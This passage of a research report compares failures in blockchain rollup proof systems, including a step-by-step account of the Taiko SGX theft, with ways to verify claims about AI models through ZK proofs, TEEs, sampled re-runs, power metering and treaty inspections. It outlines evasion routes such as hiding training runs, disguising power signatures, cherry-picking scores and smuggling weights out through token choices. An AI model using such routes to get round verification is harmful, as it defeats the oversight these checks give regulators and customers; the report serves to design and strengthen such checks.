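Earlier checks had not caught the problem. In September L2BEAT had rebuilt the new verifier and programs from their source code, but a rebuilt verifier can still be flawed. In the spring, two consultants from zkSecurity (2026) had spent eight weeks auditing OpenVM 2.0, including the step that compresses its proofs, though the audit may not have covered the fault in Scroll's contract. Frequent changes make the problem worse, and L2BEAT counts nine critical changes a year to Scroll's contracts. When Scroll's critical code was only weeks old, L2BEAT calculated that 46% of all recorded exploits of code bugs had hit even newer code.

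### A flaw in SP1 that did not reach Ethereum

In October 2026 Succinct fixed a soundness flaw in SP1, the zkVM that Base and many other projects use. An SP1 proof contains tables of numbers and a description of each table's dimensions, but the verifier did not check that the tables matched their descriptions. A dishonest prover could therefore make different stages of the check use inconsistent data, so that the verifier accepted a false result. Vitalis Salis found the flaw through Immunefi's bug bounty programme. It affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0, according to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026).

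The flaw did not affect rollups because it was in a verifier that is written in the programming language Rust and runs on ordinary computers. Ethereum contracts usually check SP1's proofs after they have been converted to a much smaller format, either Groth16 or Plonk, and Succinct found that the verifiers for both formats were unaffected. The only exposed deployment Succinct identified was its own Prover Network, which accepted proofs from outside provers, and Succinct updated it. Anyone else who uses the Rust verifier to check proofs from strangers has to install version 6.8.1, because no security council can install it for them.

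### The forged proofs at Taiko

Taiko relied partly on Intel's SGX hardware. An SGX machine had to register before Taiko's contract would accept its signatures. To register, it submitted a document from Intel's hardware that identified the program it was running and the publisher who had signed that program. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traces the theft of 22 June 2026 to two failures. Someone had put the publisher's secret signing key in a public GitHub repository, and the contract did not check whether a program was running in debug mode, which lets the machine's owner read the program's memory.

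The attacker used the exposed key to sign Taiko's genuine program and ran it in debug mode. The contract registered the machine because the program and the publisher were both on its list. The attacker then read the machine's own signing key from its memory and used it to sign a state that had never existed on Taiko. The contracts on Ethereum accepted this state and paid out about $1.7 million. The hardware worked as Intel had designed it, and unlike the hardware attacks of 2025, this one required no device between the processor and its memory.

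Taiko had other proof systems. BlockSec, quoted by Coin Insider, described Raiko, the software the exposed key belonged to, as Taiko's "multi-prover stack". OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Re-Audit* describes contracts that can check SGX signatures as well as proofs from two zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1. But forged SGX evidence was enough to carry out the theft. If the contract had also required a ZK proof, the attacker would have needed a second flaw.

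Nobody used an override in time to prevent the theft, but people limited it. Taiko's block producers stopped producing blocks, and at about 2 a.m. New York time that Monday Taiko announced that it had stopped all withdrawals, according to The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit*. Without these steps, the attacker, whose machine was still on the contract's list, could have kept signing false states until the money ran out.

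### Zcash, which had no council

Zcash is a cryptocurrency with its own blockchain, so its coins aren't held in a contract that a council could upgrade. Orchard, its main pool of private payments, uses ZK proofs to show that each payment is legitimate without revealing the amounts. In the days before 2 June 2026, a researcher named Taylor privately told a small group of engineers about a critical flaw in the Orchard circuit, according to Asianet Newsable.

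The engineers repaired the flaw in two steps. They first used a soft fork, which tightens the rules so that blocks with certain transactions no longer count, to keep all Orchard payments out of new blocks. For a while the network followed two competing versions of its history, and 25 blocks had to be discarded before the stricter version won on 2 June. At about 3 a.m. UTC on 3 June, a hard fork, which is a rule change that everyone has to install, corrected the circuit and allowed Orchard payments again. Without the forks, the flaw would have remained, since nobody holds a key that could override the proofs.

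Zcash's emergency forks were therefore about as fast as a council. They still depended on a few people who knew a secret, and the network had to accept the first fork before most users could know why. A rollup cannot copy this method, because its deposits sit in a contract on Ethereum, which a fork of the rollup does not change. Aztec had given up control of its contracts, so it could only warn users about the flaw in V5 and prepare a new version.

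The repair also could not show whether anyone had already used the flaw. Anyone can add up the balances on Scroll, but outsiders can see only the total that enters and leaves the Orchard pool, so they would detect counterfeit coins only if more came out than had ever gone in. There is no public evidence of counterfeiting, but public records cannot rule it out. A proposal called Ironwood would have tested for it by moving holders to a new, verified pool, since forged coins would have appeared as a surplus when the old pool emptied, but the developers abandoned the plan. Soon after the flaw became public, the investor Arthur Hayes sold all his Zcash, and the price briefly crashed to $250.

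### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out the number of days where the published accounts do not establish it.

| Case | Kind of failure | Who acted | Days from report to repair | Without an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP Mainnet, August 2024 | Bugs in the fraud proofs | Optimism Foundation | | Flawed disputes stay open to everyone |
| Scroll, April 2025 | Soundness | Council | 8 | Scroll's own machines could prove something false |
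| Scroll, May 2025 | Soundness | Council | 23 | Same |
| ZKsync, July 2025 | Soundness | ZKsync, by emergency upgrade | | A malicious validator could prove something false |
| Scroll, August 2025 | Liveness | Council | | Withdrawals stay frozen |
| Scroll, February 2026 | Liveness | Council | About a week | An outsider could freeze withdrawals |
| Zcash, June 2026 | Critical circuit flaw | Developers and the network | A few | Flaw stays in use |
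| Taiko, June 2026 | Soundness | Taiko | Stopped the same day, after the theft | The thief could continue |
| SP1, October 2026 | Soundness, off Ethereum | Succinct and each operator | | Same, since no override existed |
| Scroll, November 2026 | Soundness | Scroll's team | 7 | Anyone with prover access could forge a root |

People found the soundness failures by reading code, usually because they had written it or hoped for a bounty. No contract detected any of them. Only the August 2025 outage was discovered through an alert from the running system.

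The cases also suggest that Buterin's *p*, the chance that a proof system fails, should be read as the chance that a thief finds a flaw first and can use it. Scroll alone had at least three soundness flaws in 19 months, so a young proof system very likely contains one, and the 1% in the earlier calculations would be far too low for the chance that a flaw exists. Restricting who may submit proofs makes theft less likely, and the one theft in the table happened where an outsider could register their own machine.

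We cannot reliably estimate that chance from these cases. A thief got to one of the six soundness failures in the table first. If the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 0.4% to 64%. But they are not a random sample, because Scroll appears five times at least partly because its council published reports, and other teams may have repaired flaws quietly. The table also leaves out flaws that nobody has found or disclosed, including any that an attacker knows about today and is waiting to use until deposits grow or a second prover has a bug.

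## What claims about an AI system can be checked, and by what independent means?

Outsiders can at least partly check three common claims about an AI system: that a particular model produced an output, that an evaluation score belongs to that model, and that a training run stayed under a compute limit. The first claim has the most exact check, a ZK proof that works much like a rollup's validity proof. The third is the hardest to check because it is partly a claim that no other training happened, and a proof about one logged run cannot show that.

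### What a proof of each claim would state

A ZK proof refers to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, through a commitment. The commitment is a short fingerprint that the developer publishes once and cannot later match to different weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the first claim as an equation, *y = F(W, x, r)*, where *F* is the computation, *W* the committed weights, *x* the prompt, *r* a random seed that the server did not choose, and *y* the output. The equation needs a seed because language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The other two claims take longer to state.

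| Claim | What the proof would state | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| This output came from this model | The committed weights, run on this prompt with this seed, give exactly this text | Which model the fingerprint belongs to; whether the text is true |
| This evaluation score belongs to this model | The committed weights, run on these questions and graded by this program, score 82% | Whether customers get the same weights; whether the model trained on the questions; how many attempts the developer made |
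| This training run stayed under the limit | This procedure turned these starting weights and this data into the final weights, using at most this many operations | The work behind the starting weights; any run missing from the log |

If a provider publishes the fingerprint of a cheap model under the name of an expensive one, every proof about it will pass. Anyone can recompute an open model's fingerprint from the public weights, but with a closed model, customers have to rely on somebody who has tested the model behind the fingerprint. Even the right fingerprint doesn't show how much work the provider did. Gong and Liu (2026) found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a model of the declared size can have weights that need far less computation, and proofs about it still pass.

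A correct proof about a score can still be misleading. Suppose a model averages 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. A developer who runs the test 20 times and publishes the best result can expect to report about 82%, and can prove that a run produced that score. An auditor prevents this by choosing the random seed.

The starting weights create a similar gap in the compute claim. A developer could train a model for months, save the weights and then log only a short run that begins from them. The proof would correctly show a small amount of computation. Starting from random weights generated from a public seed would close this gap, but the developer could still have trained another model without logging it.

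Five kinds of check bear on these claims, and they rely on different things.

| Check | What it relies on | Does the checker need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| ZK proof | The cryptography, and circuits and verifiers without soundness bugs | No |
| TEE attestation | The chip's manufacturer, the machine's physical security and the program inside | No |
| Re-running a sample | A complete log and a well-chosen tolerance for numerical differences | Usually |
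| Physical measurement | Sensors the operator cannot tamper with, and a known link between their readings and the computation | No |
| Human inspection | Access to the site, and people who notice problems and report them | Sometimes |

### ZK proofs that an output came from a model

Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. A method called sumcheck lets a prover convince a verifier that such a sum is correct. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the problem halves in size, so a sum of 32,768 products takes 15 rounds. For steps that don't reduce easily to addition and multiplication, engineers fix a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

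These proofs can have flaws like the missing equation in a rollup's circuit. Sable, Solberg's system, calculates modulo a prime number of about 2.1 billion, so larger numbers wrap around as on a clock. If an equation held only because the numbers wrapped, a prover could change the computation and still pass. Sable must therefore keep every intermediate result below the prime. The table method also becomes unsound if the number of lookups exceeds the prime. A single text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, so Sable splits them into groups of at most about a billion.

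The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) had processed 2,048 tokens (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). On 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Only about 17 billion of these are active for any one token, which greatly reduces the computation needed for the proof (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). At FlashProve's speed, that takes about nine seconds.

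| System | Model | Tokens proved per second on one GPU | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Under 200 kB |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | 18.8 MB |

The systems ran on different GPUs and with different text lengths, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Attestable's figure comes from a company that has not published its code.

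Proving still takes far more computing than running the model. Help Net Security gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. That range compares proving a text with having the model read it as a prompt. Generating the text token by token takes longer, so the ratio would be lower in live service. At 72 times, proving one reply in a hundred would increase the provider's GPU time by at most 72%. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one.

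Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for an integer version of the model. Providers normally use floating-point numbers, which carry a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating point, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A proof needs one exact answer, so engineers define a version of the model in which every rounding step is fixed.

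The integer version is a slightly different model. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit original on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the 6.8% applied independently at each position, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. This explains why, in a test reported in Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A provider that wants its proofs to pass therefore has to serve the integer version. Solberg found that the integer version ran as fast as an 8-bit floating-point version for a single request, and at 79% of that version's speed with 32 requests at once. For two Qwen3 models, it scored within 1.7 points of the 16-bit original on two standard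 benchmarks.

FlashProve and Sable also prove different statements. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's first choice after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, and the proof still passes if somebody cuts the reply short. Sable checks every token, the rule for stopping and the random choices. But its proofs reveal something about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model completely, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, though Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes might reveal something about them.

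FlashProve's default setting suits a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one token. Proving a thousand questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU and produce 19 GB of proofs. This would support the second claim for a simple benchmark, but not for an evaluation in which the model uses tools and writes long texts over many hours, because the text would not fit in the window.

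Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts only correct statements. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, and it agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. But the proofs do not cover the C++ code, and the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running program describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

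The proof also arrives after the reply. A customer could act on an altered answer before anyone notices, as Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out.

### ZK proofs about training

To prove a training run, the prover must show that each step read the committed data, calculated the error and updated the weights correctly. Published systems do this for fine-tuning in which a developer adapts a finished model by training a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on models with three to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues estimate that this is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step for its smallest add-on and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size, with texts of 2,048 tokens. Proving 10,000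 steps would take about two days at 16.8 seconds per step and nearly a month at VeriLoRA's slowest rate. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second.

None of these systems covers the original training of a large model, which uses most of the computation and is what a limit would restrict. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as orders of magnitude more complex than proving inference. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), anyone who checks a proof of training has to know the training procedure, which is often a company's trade secret.

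An approach that takes less computation is to prove only that the finished model performs as the developer claims on inputs an auditor chooses. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that this takes about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. The estimate adds up timings of separate operations on artificial data rather than timing a complete proof. Because the proof does not examine training, the time it takes does not depend on how long training lasted, and it can support a claim about a score but not one about a compute limit.

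Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have discussed extending ZK proofs to the amount of computation used in training (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Such a proof would still cover only the training runs that somebody submits.

### Attestation by the chips

A TEE can attest to the same statements with a small fraction of the computation, because the hardware only has to run the program once and sign the result. AI models need protection on both the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed inference by 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and so have an interest in a low figure. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured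 an older Nvidia chip, the H200, with a model of eight billion parameters. The slowdown was high for short inputs and few simultaneous requests, and shrank as input length and the number of requests grew.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses TEEs to make evaluation scores checkable. The developer loads the model into the protected hardware and the auditor loads the questions and the grading program, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. Users can then check that the model they are talking to is the one that took the test. The prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

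The weak point of a trusted execution environment (TEE) is that an AI developer running its own data centre has the physical access that the hardware attacks of 2025 required. To help check a compute limit, a TEE could sign a count of the operations on its own chip, but that count would not cover chips elsewhere.

### Re-running a random sample

An auditor who has the weights can check an output by running the model again, but honest re-runs do not match exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that different hardware, or a different order of operations on the same hardware, can produce slightly different numbers, and that these differences accumulate. In generated text, one changed token can change all the text after it. Auditors therefore need a tolerance that allows for rounding differences but still detects cheating.

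*DiFR* (2025) offers two methods. Token-DiFR compares tokens using the provider's random seed, which requires no change to the provider's software. It needs 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to detect a wrong configuration reliably, so it judges a batch of replies as a whole, and a provider that swapped the model for only a few of them could go undetected. Activation-DiFR compares the numbers inside the model and can detect small changes, such as coarser rounding of the weights, from a single token. *TOPLOC* compares a compressed form of these internal numbers and, in its own tests, detected every changed model, prompt or precision without a false alarm.

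Any check that tolerates variation in a model's output leaves some room to cheat. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. Whenever the honest software might have produced either of two tokens, the attacker can encode information in the choice. They measured how much variation is legitimate on open models with three to 30 billion parameters, so that a verifier can flag anything beyond that.

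An auditor can often check which model produced a provider's outputs by re-running a small random sample, whereas re-running everything would double the computation. Suppose a model other than the one claimed produced 1% of the outputs in the provider's log, and the auditor re-runs 300 chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor therefore catches at least one false output about 95% of the time. For a given sample size, this probability depends heavily on the share of false outputs and hardly at all on the size of the log.

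| Share of outputs that are false | Chance that 300 re-runs catch one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

This assumes that a re-run always detects a false output and never flags a genuine one. If a re-run detects only 60% of false outputs, and 1% of outputs are false, 300 re-runs have an 84% chance of catching at least one, and the auditor needs about 500 for a 95% chance. If re-runs also flag 1% of genuine outputs, about three genuine outputs in a sample of 300 will look false, so a single flag can't prove cheating.

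The auditor also has to draw the sample from a complete log that the provider committed to beforehand. A provider who knows which outputs the auditor will pick can make sure that those are genuine, and an output missing from the log cannot be sampled. If the provider publishes a Merkle root of the log, customers can help detect missing outputs by asking for proof that their own replies are in it, just as Alice shows that her withdrawal is under a state root.

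*SciCheck* (2026) uses the same idea for training. The trainer divides the run into segments and commits to its checkpoints, the saved weights at the start and end of each segment. The verifier picks segments using randomness that did not exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the next block. It restores the starting weights, repeats the steps, and measures how far its result is from the committed end weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the trainer had faked a tenth of the segments, checking 30 would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

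The main drawbacks of checking training by re-running it are the storage it needs and the trust it requires. Xia and colleagues describe a system that saves intermediate results during fine-tuning and re-runs samples in a TEE. It slowed training by 11–36%, and a 14-billion-parameter model needed 179–304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples, or roughly 90 to 150 TB for a million. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to remove the numerical differences between hardware. The trainer calculates in higher precision and stores its rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. But the developer of a closed model has to share the weights with the auditor, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's verdict.

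*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method between sampling and a full proof. The provider commits to all the numbers inside the model and reveals only those along one path through it. For Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds. The method is faster because it replaces a cryptographic guarantee with an assumption, based on experiments, that different computations produce distinguishable numbers.

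### Power meters, network limits and inspectors

Checking whether a developer has kept to a limit on training requires evidence of training it did not log, and physical measurements can provide some of that evidence. The chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it gradually speeds up or slows down. The detector needs only a meter on the building's power supply that takes at least two readings a second.

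They tested it on simulated power readings. In five-minute windows, it detected at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of the windows when the site was serving a model. At that rate, an honest site would trigger about three alarms a day, so they also tested a stricter rule for whole days. Only one of eight ways to disguise training defeated the detector, and its strongest form hid up to 73% of the windows. Over a day, the stricter rule still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93–267% more computation.

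Real data centres may be less tidy than the simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector. The evidence from real hardware comes from sensors much closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite a probe on the GPU's power cables that separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, and a method using the chips' own readings that reached 98.2%. The second method's accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

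A site's total energy use limits how much computation it could have performed, which detecting training alone does not reveal. Suppose the legal limit on a training run is 10^25 operations and the chips can do at most 10^12 operations per joule. A site that used 2 GWh, or 7.2 × 10^12 joules, cannot have performed more than 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so no run there broke the limit, whatever the log contains. If the site used 20 GWh, the ceiling would be 7.2 × 10^25, and the operator would have to account for about 86% of it as other work. An auditor could test that account by re-running a sample of the work. The meter would not cover chips in another building.

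Another check is to limit the speed of network connections between groups of chips. Chips in a large training run have to exchange a lot of data, so a group with a slow outside connection cannot join a run that extends beyond the group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers these limits one of the most effective options if governments need a check soon, because the technology already exists. But new training methods might need less bandwidth, and a strict limit could also block permitted uses such as generating video. The paper also describes a method in which an inspector reviews the code on some chips while measuring their power use. Later, the inspector only has to check that the power use still matches.

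Staff can reveal things that no log records, such as a second data centre or a deleted run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent ways for governments to check each other's AI projects. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues expect the six together to provide substantial redundancy, but caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested by people trying to break them.

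## Which rollup safeguards would work for AI verification?

Using several independent checks should carry over well from rollups to AI. Delays, councils and bounties need more adaptation, because nobody can take back a leaked model, rival states have little reason to give each other control of their chips, and a false claim about an AI system may never be discovered. Researchers who design checks on AI mostly model them on nuclear arms control, so the comparison with rollups is this report's inference, as are the calculations, the levels of reliance and the worked example.

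### Who proposes layered checks, and who doubts them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven would use on-site inspectors, five would protect whistleblowers, four would use proofs of training, and three would re-run declared work. One of the eight is RAND's six-layer scheme. In another, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the ideal technologies do not exist yet, but argue that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often replace them. An Oxford-led report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), analyses several possible agreements and deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

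Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also recommends a layered approach that combines technical checks with intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm with a commercial interest in the subject. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A report by the think tank IFP then urged the government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments agreed in September that the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

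Several experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect much less from those talks, at most a system for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow.

There are also technical doubts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty are speculative or still need research, and that those ready now have limited use in one. An article in Lawfare calls verification possible but "not trivial".

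Each layer also helps only with the gap it covers. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheat will choose the easiest route, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If the checks on declared training runs catch 99% of lies but the search for secret data centres finds only 30% of them, a government that wants to cheat will build a secret data centre. A fourth check on declared runs won't make that data centre easier to find.

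Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part to fail as dangerous models take less computation to train. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It identified the owners of 15.7 million, but some of the rest have no known owner. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

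### Which checks fail for different reasons

Two rollup provers can depend on the same specification, program or upgrade key. Similarly, separate AI checks often depend on the same developer's account of its own work.

| Pair of checks | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| ZK proof and TEE | A run missing from the log, or a mistake in the program that both apply |
| ZK proof and re-run | The same |
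| TEE and re-run on the same make of chip | A backdoor from the manufacturer, or a run missing from the log |
| Re-run and power meter | Chips at another site, or a run small enough to hide in the meter's error |
| Any technical check and employees | A small, loyal group that controls the site |

A ZK proof and a TEE work well together for verifying that an output came from a particular model, because the proof relies on mathematics and the TEE on hardware. A re-run and a power meter are a better pair for verifying a limit on training, because the meter also registers work that the developer left out of its log. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly judged that signed statements from chips in a rival's own data centre are probably not enough on their own, and that outside measurements should be harder to manipulate.

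Employees can also make the other checks less likely to fail. To defeat those checks, somebody has to find the hardware flaw, open the server or swap the chip design, and Baker and colleagues note that each of these people might tell others. A second rollup prover doesn't protect the first in this way.

However, each extra check on an AI system can also leak secrets. A rollup's data is public, so adding a prover reveals nothing, but a device attached to an AI company's chips might let a rival copy the model. If each of six devices had an independent 1% chance of leaking the model, the developer would face a 5.9% chance of a leak it couldn't undo. Designers therefore can't simply keep adding checks, even if each one is cheap.

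The best way to combine the checks also depends on how much harm false alarms do. Suppose three independent checks each catch 90% of false claims and wrongly flag 5% of true ones, and one claim in a hundred is false.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False claims caught | Honest claims flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one check flags the claim | 99.9% | 14.3% | 7% |
| At least two flag it | 97.2% | 0.7% | 58% |
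| All three flag it | 72.9% | 0.01% | 98% |

If a state accused its rival whenever one check flagged a claim, 14 out of 15 accusations would be wrong. If it waited until all three checks flagged the claim, more than a quarter of the false claims would pass. A rollup's contract has to accept or reject a root, but governments have more options. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and partial penalties. One flag could lead to a request for clarification and two to an investigation. A shutdown or an accusation would follow only if all three checks flagged the claim or the investigation found something.

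### Who settles a disagreement about a secret model?

When two rollup proofs disagree, anyone can recompute the accounts from public data. With a closed AI model, only the developer has the weights, so nobody else can produce a second proof to expose a false one. If the developer exploited a flaw in its ZK system to attribute an output to the wrong model, only the developer could prove the correct output. Comparing proofs therefore works as it does on a rollup only when the model is open.

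Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" for secret work. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, so the developer can't tamper with the test. The developer controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and wired connections, and checks what people carry out. The developer's model and data go in, and the output can be as little as a yes or no.

If the verifier buys the same make of chip as the developer, a hidden backdoor in the chip could give both of them the same false result. The verifier can ask the developer to convert its code for other hardware, but simulating the original chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computation. Rounding differences can also cause mismatches, so a mismatch is weaker evidence than two contradictory proofs.

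The cluster also needs a record of what went in and out of the developer's machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that both sides could trust to capture this traffic for later checks. The paper does not address undeclared chips.

Even with these tools, a trusted cluster resembles a rollup that accepts challenges only from a fixed list. If the verifier is unavailable or reluctant to start a dispute, no one else can. A second cluster run by another country would help, but the model could leak from there too.

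### Would states accept a council?

The closest proposal to a security council comes from research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), secure devices attached to AI chips that could report what the chips do or refuse to run forbidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that key states, or a large majority of participants, would have to sign any change to the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would require a supermajority to change the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a setting within an agreed range.

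*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a basic scheme in which a few major states or blocs hold the keys and must all sign every update. Under a majority rule, other states could agree on rules that slow down one country's chips, so the report predicts that every major power will demand a veto.

A state with a veto could secretly find a way around the devices, refuse to sign the repair and become the only state free of the rules. Rollup councils have a milder form of this problem. On OP Mainnet, an attacker would once have had to bribe four members to stay idle. With three states, no threshold prevents both a blocked repair and rules imposed on an unwilling state. If all three must sign, one can block a repair, and if two are enough, they can impose rules on the third.

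The flexHEG proposal reduces the danger of a deadlock by having each update expire after a set time, for instance three months, unless some fraction of the members extend it. A hostile member then can't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. But if an extension needs too few signatures, a state could secretly extend the old rules for some of its own chips after agreeing to stricter ones.

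For these reasons, an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, according to the report. The devices would produce evidence but not block anything. A state that caught its rival cheating could leave the agreement at once, without first breaking the restrictions on its own chips, so the cheater would gain a smaller lead.

A council under such an agreement would judge evidence rather than hold master keys. Arms control offers a precedent in its standing commissions of experts, where governments discuss ambiguous findings. A council for AI could suspend trust in a flawed proof system, order a re-run or withdraw a certificate, but it could not reverse a training run.

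Claims that companies make to customers are easier to safeguard, because a council of outside auditors would need no control over the chips. It could withdraw a false certificate and require a notice to everyone who had relied on it. Customers would still have to trust that the company's payments didn't influence the auditors.

### What a delay can still stop

A rollup's contract can hold money back until a claim is checked, but in AI the harmful event has often already happened by then. If a training run exceeds a limit, the model exists as soon as the run ends, and its developer can copy it. Deleting one copy doesn't show that there are no others.

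A waiting period helps only if it comes before a step that has not yet been taken. Regulators could require one before a company releases a model's weights, offers the model to the public or continues a run past an agreed amount of computation. The last option may be the most useful for long runs. If a developer had to stop for a check after every tenth of the permitted computation, a false declaration caught at the next check would have gained it at most a tenth of the limit, not counting any work it had hidden.

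Operating licences work in a similar way. A flexHEG device could lock its chips unless the authorities renewed a licence. This would also disable chips that had supposedly gone missing. Expiry has the opposite effect on rollup pauses, which have to end so that users can get their money. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that short renewal times help new rules take effect quickly, while a three-month licence could cover much or all of a large training run. But short licences give whoever signs them more power over honest users, so they need a fallback that keeps some services running. One option in the flexHEG proposal is a basic set of rules that always allows small computations.

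Delays in finding a flaw also affect whether anyone can check for past abuse. Scroll could check its past batches for forged proofs because the data was still available. AI companies may have to delete customers' prompts, and Baker and colleagues suggest keeping usage data for perhaps only days to protect privacy. If a flaw in the proof system came to light a year later, nobody could re-run the deleted work to see whether a provider had exploited it. Keeping a small random sample for longer would leave some evidence, and Baker and colleagues estimate that this would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

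### Finding flaws when nothing visible goes missing

A false claim about an AI system may leave no trace, like forged coins in Zcash's Orchard pool and unlike the theft of a rollup's deposits. A customer who receives a cheaper model may notice only that the answers seem a little worse, and a government may never learn that its rival trained a second model. A long period without known failures is therefore even weaker evidence of reliability for AI checks than for rollups.

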